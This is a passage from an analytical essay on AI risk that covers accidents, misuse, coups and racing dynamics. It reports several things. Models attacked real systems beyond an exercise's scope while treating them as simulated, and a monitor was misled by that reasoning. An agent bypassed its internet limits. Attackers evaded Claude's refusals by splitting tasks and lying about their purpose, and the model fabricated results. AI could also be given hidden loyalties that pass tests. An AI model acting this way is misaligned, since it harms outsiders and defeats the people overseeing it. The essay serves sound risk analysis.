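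The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, then reran the model from various points. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the model did not simply lack the knowledge to recognise the internet.

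The new tests also changed how the other two models looked. In July the research model seemed to have behaved best because it stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had seemed the worst because it continued after recognising a real company, but it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its error was closer to misreading an instruction, although it was reckless not to check.

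Irregular's account partly supports the harsher reading. Its instructions for the exercise with the matching name listed the internal addresses where the models should find the target, and the models that attacked the real site had not been told to go there. Anthropic points out that no prompt specified which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that a careful contractor would have asked about the instructions.

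A separate set of tests makes it harder to blame everything on the faulty connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

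Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between copies and no attempt to conceal evidence. This finding is only partly against its interest, since a company would rather report recklessness than a model with plans of its own. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If the findings hold, the two faults do not amount to an independent goal, because recklessness is a bad way of pursuing an assigned task and has no effect without one. The models still fell short of what human direction requires, because nobody who gave them the exercise would have endorsed the attacks. DeepMind's researchers, who count even an instinctive bias as a kind of knowledge, would probably class the Mythos 5 case as misalignment.

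The case therefore supports a narrower claim than Anthropic made in July. A model can do serious damage to strangers without any aim outside its task, but better instructions and a correct set-up might not be enough to prevent it. Training is also part of the remedy. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released a version trained without those exercises, which its employees found much more usable, and it now calls that choice a mistake.

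### Can people correct such accidents in time?

Carlsmith expects little existential risk from AI that doesn't seek power, in effect because people can correct its errors. An AI with an ordinary malfunction doesn't conceal the harm or resist shutdown, so people notice the harm and can switch the system off and repair it before it does anything worse.

Anthropic's experience supports the point about switching systems off. Staff began their review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents by the next day. No model tried to prevent this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, later models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A rate of 30 per cent is still poor, but the improvement suggests that developers can reduce this kind of fault once they know about it.

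Noticing the harm took much longer. The models did not conceal their actions, yet nobody at Anthropic found the April breaches until July, when another company's disclosure prompted a search. That search missed the January breach, which was found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for more. An error can evidently go unseen for months if it looks like normal work and there is too much of that work to read.

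The same error can also mislead the tools people use to detect it. Anthropic tested one of its automated AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. As far as Anthropic could tell, nobody had designed the reasoning to fool a monitor, so an error can escape detection without any intent to hide it.

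### From catastrophe to permanent loss

Slow detection makes a large accident more likely, but humanity may still recover from one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which analyses how AI systems and their safeguards might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on separating recoverable disasters from existential ones. They count three outcomes as existential: the death of every human, a collapse that permanently destroys the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. A civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if people survive, can rebuild and still have meaningful influence over the future.

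Their paper is conceptual. It contains no probabilities, and they say they don't carry out the standard engineering procedure its subtitle might suggest, so it can't show how likely an accident is to become permanent. But they seem right that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and that evidence for one step doesn't establish the next.

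Expert surveys can blur this distinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive, and the world has absorbed financial losses far above $100 billion. The highest of the leading estimates, 21.5 per cent, was for dangerous AI capabilities. That class combines malicious use, misaligned systems and system failures, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for accidents, let alone existential ones.

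The grid accident falls well short of an existential catastrophe. Even if a continent lost power for weeks and millions died, people elsewhere could send equipment and engineers, and the survivors would know what had gone wrong. The accident would lead to permanent loss only if something prevented people both from intervening and from recovering.

An accident can happen too fast for people to stop it. The malicious package ran on 15 systems before the library's own security removed it, and the grid's engineers had only minutes to act. But a fast failure can still be recoverable, and it is often easier to notice than a slow one.

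Identical systems are a more serious problem because they can all fail at once, leaving none to help the others. Suppose ten regions run unrelated grid systems, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of collapse in a given year. The chance that all ten collapse in the same year is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in a hundred thousand trillion. If they all run the same software and it fails everywhere under the same conditions, the chance is 2 per cent. The expected number of collapses is 0.2 a year in both cases, but in the second, all ten regions collapse together and no neighbour has power to spare. Irregular reports a mild form of shared error in which models belonging to several of its customers attacked the same real website. They did so in only a small fraction of runs, so this is evidence of a common weakness but not of simultaneous failure.

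Some effects of an AI's mistake continue after people have corrected the system. If a laboratory asked an AI to design a virus that spreads a vaccine among wild animals, and the AI misjudged how the virus would behave in humans, switching off the AI wouldn't stop the virus. Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination, which doesn't resist cleanup, is less reassuring here because a virus multiplies while people work out what happened. Similarly, if a government let an AI launch missiles in response to an apparent attack, one misread signal could start a war before anybody checked, and correcting the AI afterward wouldn't bring the missiles back.

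These accidents are the most likely to become existential, and the correctability argument is weakest here because it concerns the machine more than the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki's demand still applies. A virus would have to reach isolated populations and kill nearly everyone it infected, or leave too few survivors to rebuild. A nuclear war would have to do more than destroy the countries fighting it. In both cases, people would also first have to give an error-prone system access to a laboratory or an arsenal, with no effective check between its output and the result. Such an accident is possible without independent goals, but it requires both an unusually destructive technology and a failure of ordinary precautions, which makes it considerably less likely than the catastrophes the experts had in mind.

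## Misuse: AI that does what a harmful operator wants

Someone who misuses AI wants the harm and will try to keep the system running, whereas people who cause an accident usually want to stop it. The managers of the power company didn't want a blackout, and Anthropic didn't want its models to break into strangers' computers. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, admit that what counts as harmful depends on people's values, so they try to stick to cases that large parts of society would condemn. One of their examples is the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance to persecute the Uyghurs.

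An AI system that reliably serves its operator avoids the central danger in the misalignment argument, that it will turn against him, but it will also use all its abilities to help him do harm if he asks. A human chemist whose employer asks for nerve gas may refuse, stall or call the police, whereas a fully obedient AI chemist would do none of these things. Harmful projects usually need help from people who might object to them, and obedient AI removes this natural safeguard.

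The risk depends on who has the AI. If almost anybody can use it, small groups may gain means of killing that only states used to have. A few people may be able to seize or keep power if only they control it, because they would no longer have to persuade soldiers, officials and workers to help them.

### Small groups with the means of mass harm

Successful attacks with biological weapons are very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most people have no wish to commit one, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will give malicious people of average ability the intelligence to carry out such an attack. He also thinks it may help people who are already experts do more damage.

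The risk depends on how many people have both the motive and the skill to kill millions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one adult in ten million would do it if he could, or about 600 of six billion adults. If one adult in 10,000 has the skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.06. If AI gave the skill to one adult in 100, the expected number would be six, but if AI made skilled people only 50% more common, it would be 0.09. Amodei's first worry therefore depends on AI bringing the skill to a great many people who lack it. His second worry doesn't, because it concerns people who are already dangerous.

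Skill isn't the only obstacle to misuse. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an AI-designed toxin harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients, makes it and distributes it. Governments can intervene at any of these stages, and defenders can use AI too, for example to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Defensive AI is likely to help less in biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while vaccinating millions of people takes much longer.

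### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI gives novices the skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All the participants had internet access, and 77, chosen at random, also had the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

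The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

However, so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team therefore pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains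 the true figure if their statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

There were other signs that it helped a little. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues monitored, and on average learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

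Novices did far better with AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could. Both studies used models from about the same period, so better models can't explain the difference in results.

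One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a task and can't easily learn from text. A novice may have a perfect protocol and still contaminate the cells. The other explanation is that the protocols were flawed. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and told them to use the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers.

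If the novices' main problem was a lack of hands-on skill, a more knowledgeable model might not help much, but if it was bad advice, the trial's result could go out of date as soon as the advice improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier, because the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This weakens any reassurance the trial offers about current models, though it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since nobody in the reanalysis followed the advice in a laboratory.

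Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) are more worried. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so at least part of the barrier was real in 2025.

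The trial's artificial conditions could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire the materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do both, but might have years to practise, accomplices and a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is fairly good evidence that chatbots hadn't given ordinary people a virologist's skills by the summer of 2025. It is almost no evidence of what a trained biologist could do with AI, which was Amodei's other worry.

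### A spying campaign run largely by AI

AI can do much more of the work in hacking, because hackers don't need a laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers divided the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security company test defences.

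This is a clear case of misuse, and it didn't require the AI to have goals of its own. Claude's training to refuse such requests didn't prevent it, because the attackers lied about what the requests were for. But the campaign is weaker evidence that AI gives small groups the powers of a state, since the attackers seem to have already had state backing. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Outside security experts complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its account.

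In the campaign, AI did replace people whom the attackers would otherwise have had to recruit, train and trust. This mostly saves a spy agency wages, but it could remove the main obstacle for someone planning to overthrow a government.

### Taking power without other people's help

Rulers have always depended on cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought that AI could make such refusals irrelevant. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

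1. People who want to seize power illegally need many others to cooperate, and any of these may refuse or raise the alarm.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those others, including fighting, surveillance and administration.
3. Whoever controls the AI can decide whom it obeys, and every copy can have the same loyalty.
4. Only a few companies and governments are likely to control the most capable systems.
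5. A handful of people, or even one, could therefore seize power, perhaps even in an established democracy.

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be betrayed, and the difference can be large. Suppose a plot fails if any participant betrays it, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so. A plot with 1,000 participants has about a one in 23,000 chance of staying secret. With 20 participants and an obedient AI in place of the rest, the chance is about 82 per cent. Real plots can survive a few defections, and people often wait to see what others do, so these figures are only illustrative. But a plotter might value AI for this reason even if it fought no better than the soldiers it replaced.

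The second step is the furthest from being true. An AI that only writes text can't occupy a television station, so somebody would have to put AI in charge of weapons and vehicles, or use it to direct and persuade people who still did the physical work. An army that automates gradually might not notice when its commander stops needing soldiers' consent, since each purchase of drones would have an ordinary military justification.

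Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A president or general could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could secretly make its AI loyal to himself, so that military robots running it would pass every test and then join his coup. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

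The army that bought the robots with a secret loyalty would think they were misaligned, because they followed its orders for years and then attacked it. But the robots don't have independent goals, because a person gave them their aim and would endorse what they did. The army was wrong about who was operating them. Inspecting robots for a secret loyalty would still be much the same as inspecting them for misalignment, because in both cases the inspector is looking for an aim that the system hides during tests.

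### Friederich's argument that abuse will come eventually

In 2023, the philosopher Simon Friederich made a broader case about "intent-aligned" AGI, which always tries to do what its operators want. He argued that it would give its operators enormous power, which they would almost certainly abuse catastrophically in time. They could use it as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal, or to set up a dictatorship that neither its own citizens nor foreign armies could overthrow. A dictator might also give his AI so much authority that he could no longer take it back, leaving the initially obedient system in control.

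The last possibility is no longer a case of human-directed AI. A commenter on the Forethought report noticed a related problem for plotters, who would have to trust their AI with the coup and couldn't easily bring in other people to help control it. They may be wrong in thinking that the AI is obedient.

Friederich explains his pessimism using Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which come from moving into a new situation and largely disappear afterwards, and state risks, which last as long as the situation does. He considers misalignment mainly a transition risk because it would fall to nearly zero once developers had learned to make AI do what they intend. The risk from obedient AI would continue, because although its first operators might use it to relieve poverty, power could corrupt them or worse people could succeed them.

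If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody abuses the technology catastrophically, the chance that it happens within a century is about 63 per cent, and within three centuries about 95 per cent. This example illustrates Friederich's argument, which depends on the yearly risk staying above some fixed level. If societies learned from near misses and the yearly risk halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent, which is still alarming but far from near-certainty.

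Friederich gives reasons to doubt that ordinary politics could reduce the risk. A legislature could restrict the use of powerful AI to elected leaders and regulate how they use it. But if a leader ignored the rules, an AI loyal to him would not resist, and other people might be too weak to enforce them. Friederich compares such an AI to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. The comparison is persuasive for a leader who already has a near-monopoly, but less so for the years before that, when courts can still enforce their rulings and parliament can still cut off funding.

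### Rivals, institutions and refusal

A would-be dictator has to contend with other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the claim that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world, for example by disabling its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The political scientist James Fearon, however, argues that rivals could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon steal whatever gave the leading state its advantage.

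These are good reasons to doubt that one state could conquer the rest, but they give little reason to think that its own citizens would be safe. A foreign power with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but it may be unable or unwilling to rescue another country from its president. Friederich also doubts that several AI powers could deter each other for long. Using a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious line, whereas a state could use AI for covert attacks and deny them. If deterrence failed, the result could be a war like the one Byrnes described between two obedient systems.

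Institutions inside a country can act earlier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not give someone control of the whole state. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to oversee the leading projects more closely. A legislature could require, for example, that armed robots accept an order only with codes from two separate authorities. Such measures restore some of the need for other people's consent that the technology removed. They would have to be in place before they were needed, and the people best able to introduce them are often the ones they would restrain.

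The most direct remedy is to train the AI to refuse illegitimate orders. If a president ordered the army's AI to arrest the members of parliament on the night before they voted to remove him, an AI trained this way would decline, much as the Soviet troops did. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt such rules and apply them to everyone, including their own executives.

An AI that refuses an order from the president is no longer fully directed by its operator. Whether it has goals of its own depends on where the refusal comes from. If parliament wrote the rule it is following, and could change that rule by the normal procedure, the AI still takes its aims from people, though not from the person giving the order. If the AI would keep enforcing its own idea of legitimacy whatever parliament, the courts and its developers decided, it has an independent goal, however admirable. Many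 cases are harder to classify. During a disputed election, for instance, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and the AI would have to choose between them.

Friederich accepts more independence than most. He thinks democracies may want AGI that has some goals and preferences of its own and resists capture by any individual, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts do, an arrangement he calls symbiosis. It would deal with the disloyal president but give up some of the protection that obedience provided. If the AI's preferences were bad for people, its ability to resist capture would also help it resist correction. Friederich recognises that preferences could go catastrophically wrong. The choice between his proposal and full obedience depends largely on whether one fears AI more than the people who would control it.

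Whoever controls a model's training can usually train out its refusals, so refusals restrain ordinary users much better than they restrain the head of the company or a government that has taken it over. The spies who deceived Claude got around its refusals without retraining it. A coup plotter could try the same method by telling the model that the arrests are an exercise, or by giving each task to a copy that hasn't seen the rest of the plan.

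### Which outcomes would be existential

Most misuse, including most coups, would not be an existential catastrophe. A fifty-year dictatorship is a disaster for the people who live under it, but humanity can recover. Dictators die, lose wars, run out of money or fall to their own generals. To make a dictatorship permanent, AI would have to remove nearly all of these causes of collapse. Surveillance might expose every conspiracy, and loyal machines might replace the generals. The dictator's death is harder to deal with. Friederich suggests that AI could help a dictator live much longer, but admits that this is speculative. A dictator could also instruct his AI systems to enforce his rules after he died, though he could no longer correct them.

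The dictatorship would also have to cover the world or exist alongside others that were equally secure. Otherwise a free country might outlast it or eventually help to end it. Fearon's argument about countermeasures makes a single world dictatorship less likely, but it doesn't rule out several permanent ones.

Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future as existential. If one man ruled forever through obedient machines, human influence would survive in the literal sense that a human decided everything, but that should not reassure us. The important question is whether humanity's long-term potential would be lost, which would depend partly on what the dictator wanted. Keeping everyone in misery would destroy it. The case is harder if he let people live well but never govern themselves, because people disagree about the value of self-government.

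Misuse by small groups would become an existential catastrophe mainly by causing extinction or a collapse without recovery. A deliberately released virus would face the same obstacles as an accidental one, but an attacker could set out to overcome them and would try to defeat the response. Very few murderers, however, want to kill everyone, including themselves. Terrorists who want to achieve something need some people to survive, so only a small part of even the 600 imagined above would want to cause extinction.

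In an online AI safety forum, one writer argued that the average person should expect advanced AI to be lethal whether or not it stays under control. Uncontrolled AI may kill people for its own purposes, he said, and somebody will use controlled AI to kill them. Another participant replied that the danger of misuse is no argument against the danger of misalignment, because AI powerful enough for its misuse to threaten extinction would also be dangerous when acting on its own. The first writer agreed, but said his point was about why people accept some risk of misalignment. They expect everyone to share the rewards if it is avoided, and he thought they were wrong to expect that.

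The reply is right about the logic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance that people cause one with AI if it turns out to be aligned. The total risk is 19 per cent, of which misuse accounts for 9 points. If researchers solved alignment completely, the total would fall by nearly half, to 10 per cent, all of it from misuse. Misuse would become slightly more likely, because AI would be certain to be obedient.

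The first writer's revised point also holds in a weaker form. An AI that does what it's told may not benefit most people, since most people won't be the ones giving it orders. He went further and called the technology "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", but nothing in the discussion comes close to establishing that. A dictator might oppress people without killing them, and most users of AI have no interest in mass murder.

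### Who should have access

The usual remedy for misuse by small groups is to keep dangerous capabilities away from them. Anderljung and Hazell discuss checking customers against lists of known criminals, filtering what models produce, and letting people use a model on the developer's computers without giving them a copy. The last measure matters because anyone with a copy may be able to disable the model's safeguards. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

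Restrictions on AI capabilities may prevent more good uses than bad ones, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think such restrictions are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. By that standard, detailed help with making pathogens is a strong candidate for restriction.

But whoever decides who may have the full capabilities normally keeps them too. If a government allowed only one company to run the most powerful AI, terrorists would find it much harder to get hold of, but the company's executives or the government itself could much more easily use it without anyone able to match them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing advanced systems among several parties that can check each other. Sharing them widely enough, however, would again give terrorists a chance to get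 them. Countries face the same problem. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly to prevent surveillance and human rights abuses there. If the policy succeeded completely, it would also leave the American government with fewer rivals able to restrain it.

The conflict is less severe for some capabilities than for others. A ruler doesn't need help with pathogens to control his own capital city, so keeping that help from nearly everyone does little to concentrate political power. Governments can also restrict things other than AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the research organisation RAND's advice to combine access restrictions with screening of materials, detection of misuse and deterrence. A supplier who refuses to sell dangerous materials to a stranger makes an attack harder without giving anyone a monopoly on AI. Such checks would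 be useful anyway, because relatively small specialised models can already design working viruses that infect bacteria, and rules for the largest chatbots might not cover those models.

The case for sharing is stronger for planning, persuasion and military strategy. Parliamentary committees, courts and opposition parties could use AI as capable as the executive's to examine what the executive is doing. Sharing the model with a few dozen accountable institutions, without releasing it to the public, might be enough to make a secret plot difficult while keeping the model from most of the people who would use it for terrorism.

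Hacking is the hardest case because it needs no rare material that a supplier could refuse to sell, and the same skill lets a criminal shut down a hospital or a government read the opposition's messages. The opposition would be safer if its own security staff had equally good AI, but giving the AI to more organisations creates more places somebody could steal it from.

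## Structural harm when every system obeys its operator

Companies and governments may each use obedient AI in a way that makes sense for them, yet together produce an outcome none of them wanted. Developers might neglect safety to beat each other, and states might fight a war that AI had made harder to avoid. People might also gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state because neither depends on them any more.

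### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a powerful AI system. Each can be careful and spend another six months on testing and security, or be hasty and release now. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

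If B is careful, A gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from haste and nothing from care. So haste is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies end up with 1, when they could each have had 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining the danger to the companies wouldn't solve it, because they can both understand the table and still choose haste.

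Changing the payoffs could solve the problem. Suppose a hasty company loses 2 because customers leave or a court fines it. It then gets 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a hasty one, so being careful is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect.

Repetition can help too. If the companies face the same choice with every new model, each can threaten to be hasty in every later round if the other is hasty once. A company that is hasty first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to stay careful if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing and neither believes that the next model will permanently decide the race.

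If AI is human-directed, the likelier results of a hasty release are accidents and criminals stealing poorly guarded models, because the AI has no plans of its own. A race to build AI would then mostly be an existential risk factor, meaning it would raise existential risk indirectly. Allan Dafoe pointed out in a 2020 essay that an indirect cause can still be a good place to intervene, since policies against smoking may do more about cancer than chemotherapy does.

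### Does competition or harm to outsiders cause the trouble?

Dafoe's essay also argued that if competition makes people sacrifice safety for performance, it should make them sacrifice anything else that slows them down. He called this value erosion, the gradual loss of things people care about because those who give them up compete better. He gave privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples.

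One reader found this confusing, objecting that competition often makes products safer because car buyers and parents will pay extra for safety. In the reader's view, the real problem with AI is an externality, meaning that an unsafe system endangers people who neither built it nor bought it. If it threatened only its developers and their customers, AI safety wouldn't be a big problem. When somebody else mentioned how long carmakers took to fit seat belts as standard, the reader replied that only 2 per cent of Ford's customers had chosen to pay $27 for them.

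Dafoe answered that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but a race can happen without it. By "safety" he meant only the precautions that don't also help a company win. How many of these a company gives up depends on how much extra effort improves its chances. A little more effort may decide the outcome when rivals are close, but there is less to gain from sacrificing safety when one is far ahead or the result is mostly luck.

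He gave the example of an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $100 million to each, and neither can recover what it spends on competing. If both spent nothing and tossed a coin, each could expect $50 million. But either could then win by spending a dollar, and the other could respond with two. In the standard solution, each company picks an amount at random between zero and $100 million. It spends $50 million on average and wins half the time, so on average it gains nothing. Together the companies spend as much as the contract is worth, on average, without hurting anyone else. A company could risk its own safety in the same way.

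Dafoe accepted that a race involves one kind of externality, because anything that improves one competitor's chances reduces the other's. His position is therefore close to the reader's, but the two suggest different remedies. Making developers pay for harm to the public would address the reader's problem, but rivals would still have good reason to exhaust themselves competing. The reader's point matters more for existential risk. Nearly everyone at risk is outside the race, and no developer could compensate them afterwards, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't be enough of a deterrent.

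### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's behaviour in early 2026 fits the two-company game quite well. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its policy, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in the table's right-hand column, where a company gains nothing from being careful if its rival is hasty.

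Events in the summer of 2026 fit less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without waiting for rivals to promise the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped much more of its work after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

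Some AI leaders also tried to coordinate a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. Evaluators would help with one of the conditions for cooperation in a repeated game, since rivals could learn whether a company was really being careful. But Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though Meta had held back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

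The pauses show that competition doesn't always force companies to rush. But most of the pauses were short or covered only part of the work, and they followed incidents that harmed the companies themselves, so they don't show that companies will give up a lead for the public's sake. In the game, this harm to the company is the penalty that makes care worthwhile.

If all AI were obedient, such penalties might be rarer. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because their systems had misbehaved, which embarrassed them and exposed weaknesses they needed to fix. A developer whose system did exactly what customers wanted would not have these reasons to stop, even if the customers' combined use of it was doing great harm to everyone else.

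### War between states with obedient AI

AI that found hidden weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and that one survivor is enough to deter an attack. If its rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand. Raising the chance for each to 95 per cent raises the chance of finding all ten to about 60 per cent. Deterrence could therefore survive a large improvement in detection and then fail suddenly.

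The state with the submarines wouldn't know its rival's real success rate. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do. Two states may therefore disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. A government that wrongly fears a first strike may also attack early, so countermeasures that protect the submarines will calm a crisis only if the state that owns the submarines trusts those countermeasures.

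AI also leaves leaders less time to decide, which gives them a reason to automate the decision. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't let AI decide on a launch, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might want something similar. The AI could carry out its instructions perfectly and still do worse than a person. Rendall and colleagues cite strategy scholar Kenneth Payne's view that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided.

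A state may also choose war because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states, East and West, are disputing something worth 100 to each, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war, whoever won. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting. But East's AI is improving quickly, and in ten years East will have an 80 per cent chance. East could then expect 70 from a war, so it would refuse any settlement that gave West more than 30. If West cares mostly about the long run, it does better to fight now and expect 40.

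Both sides lose by this. If East could guarantee West a permanent share of, say, 45, both would prefer that to war. But in ten years East will have every reason to break its promise, and West knows it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It arises when power shifts enough and neither side can guarantee a bargain, even if no one is malicious and every machine obeys.

Preventive war over AI seems fairly unlikely for now. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large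 share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help to monitor arms control agreements and perhaps allow states to make binding commitments, which East and West cannot do. Governments can also reduce the risk somewhat without new technology. In September 2026 Washington announced a channel for talking to Beijing about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel might stop a misunderstanding from escalating, but it wouldn't make East's promise credible.

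### Losing influence without a coup

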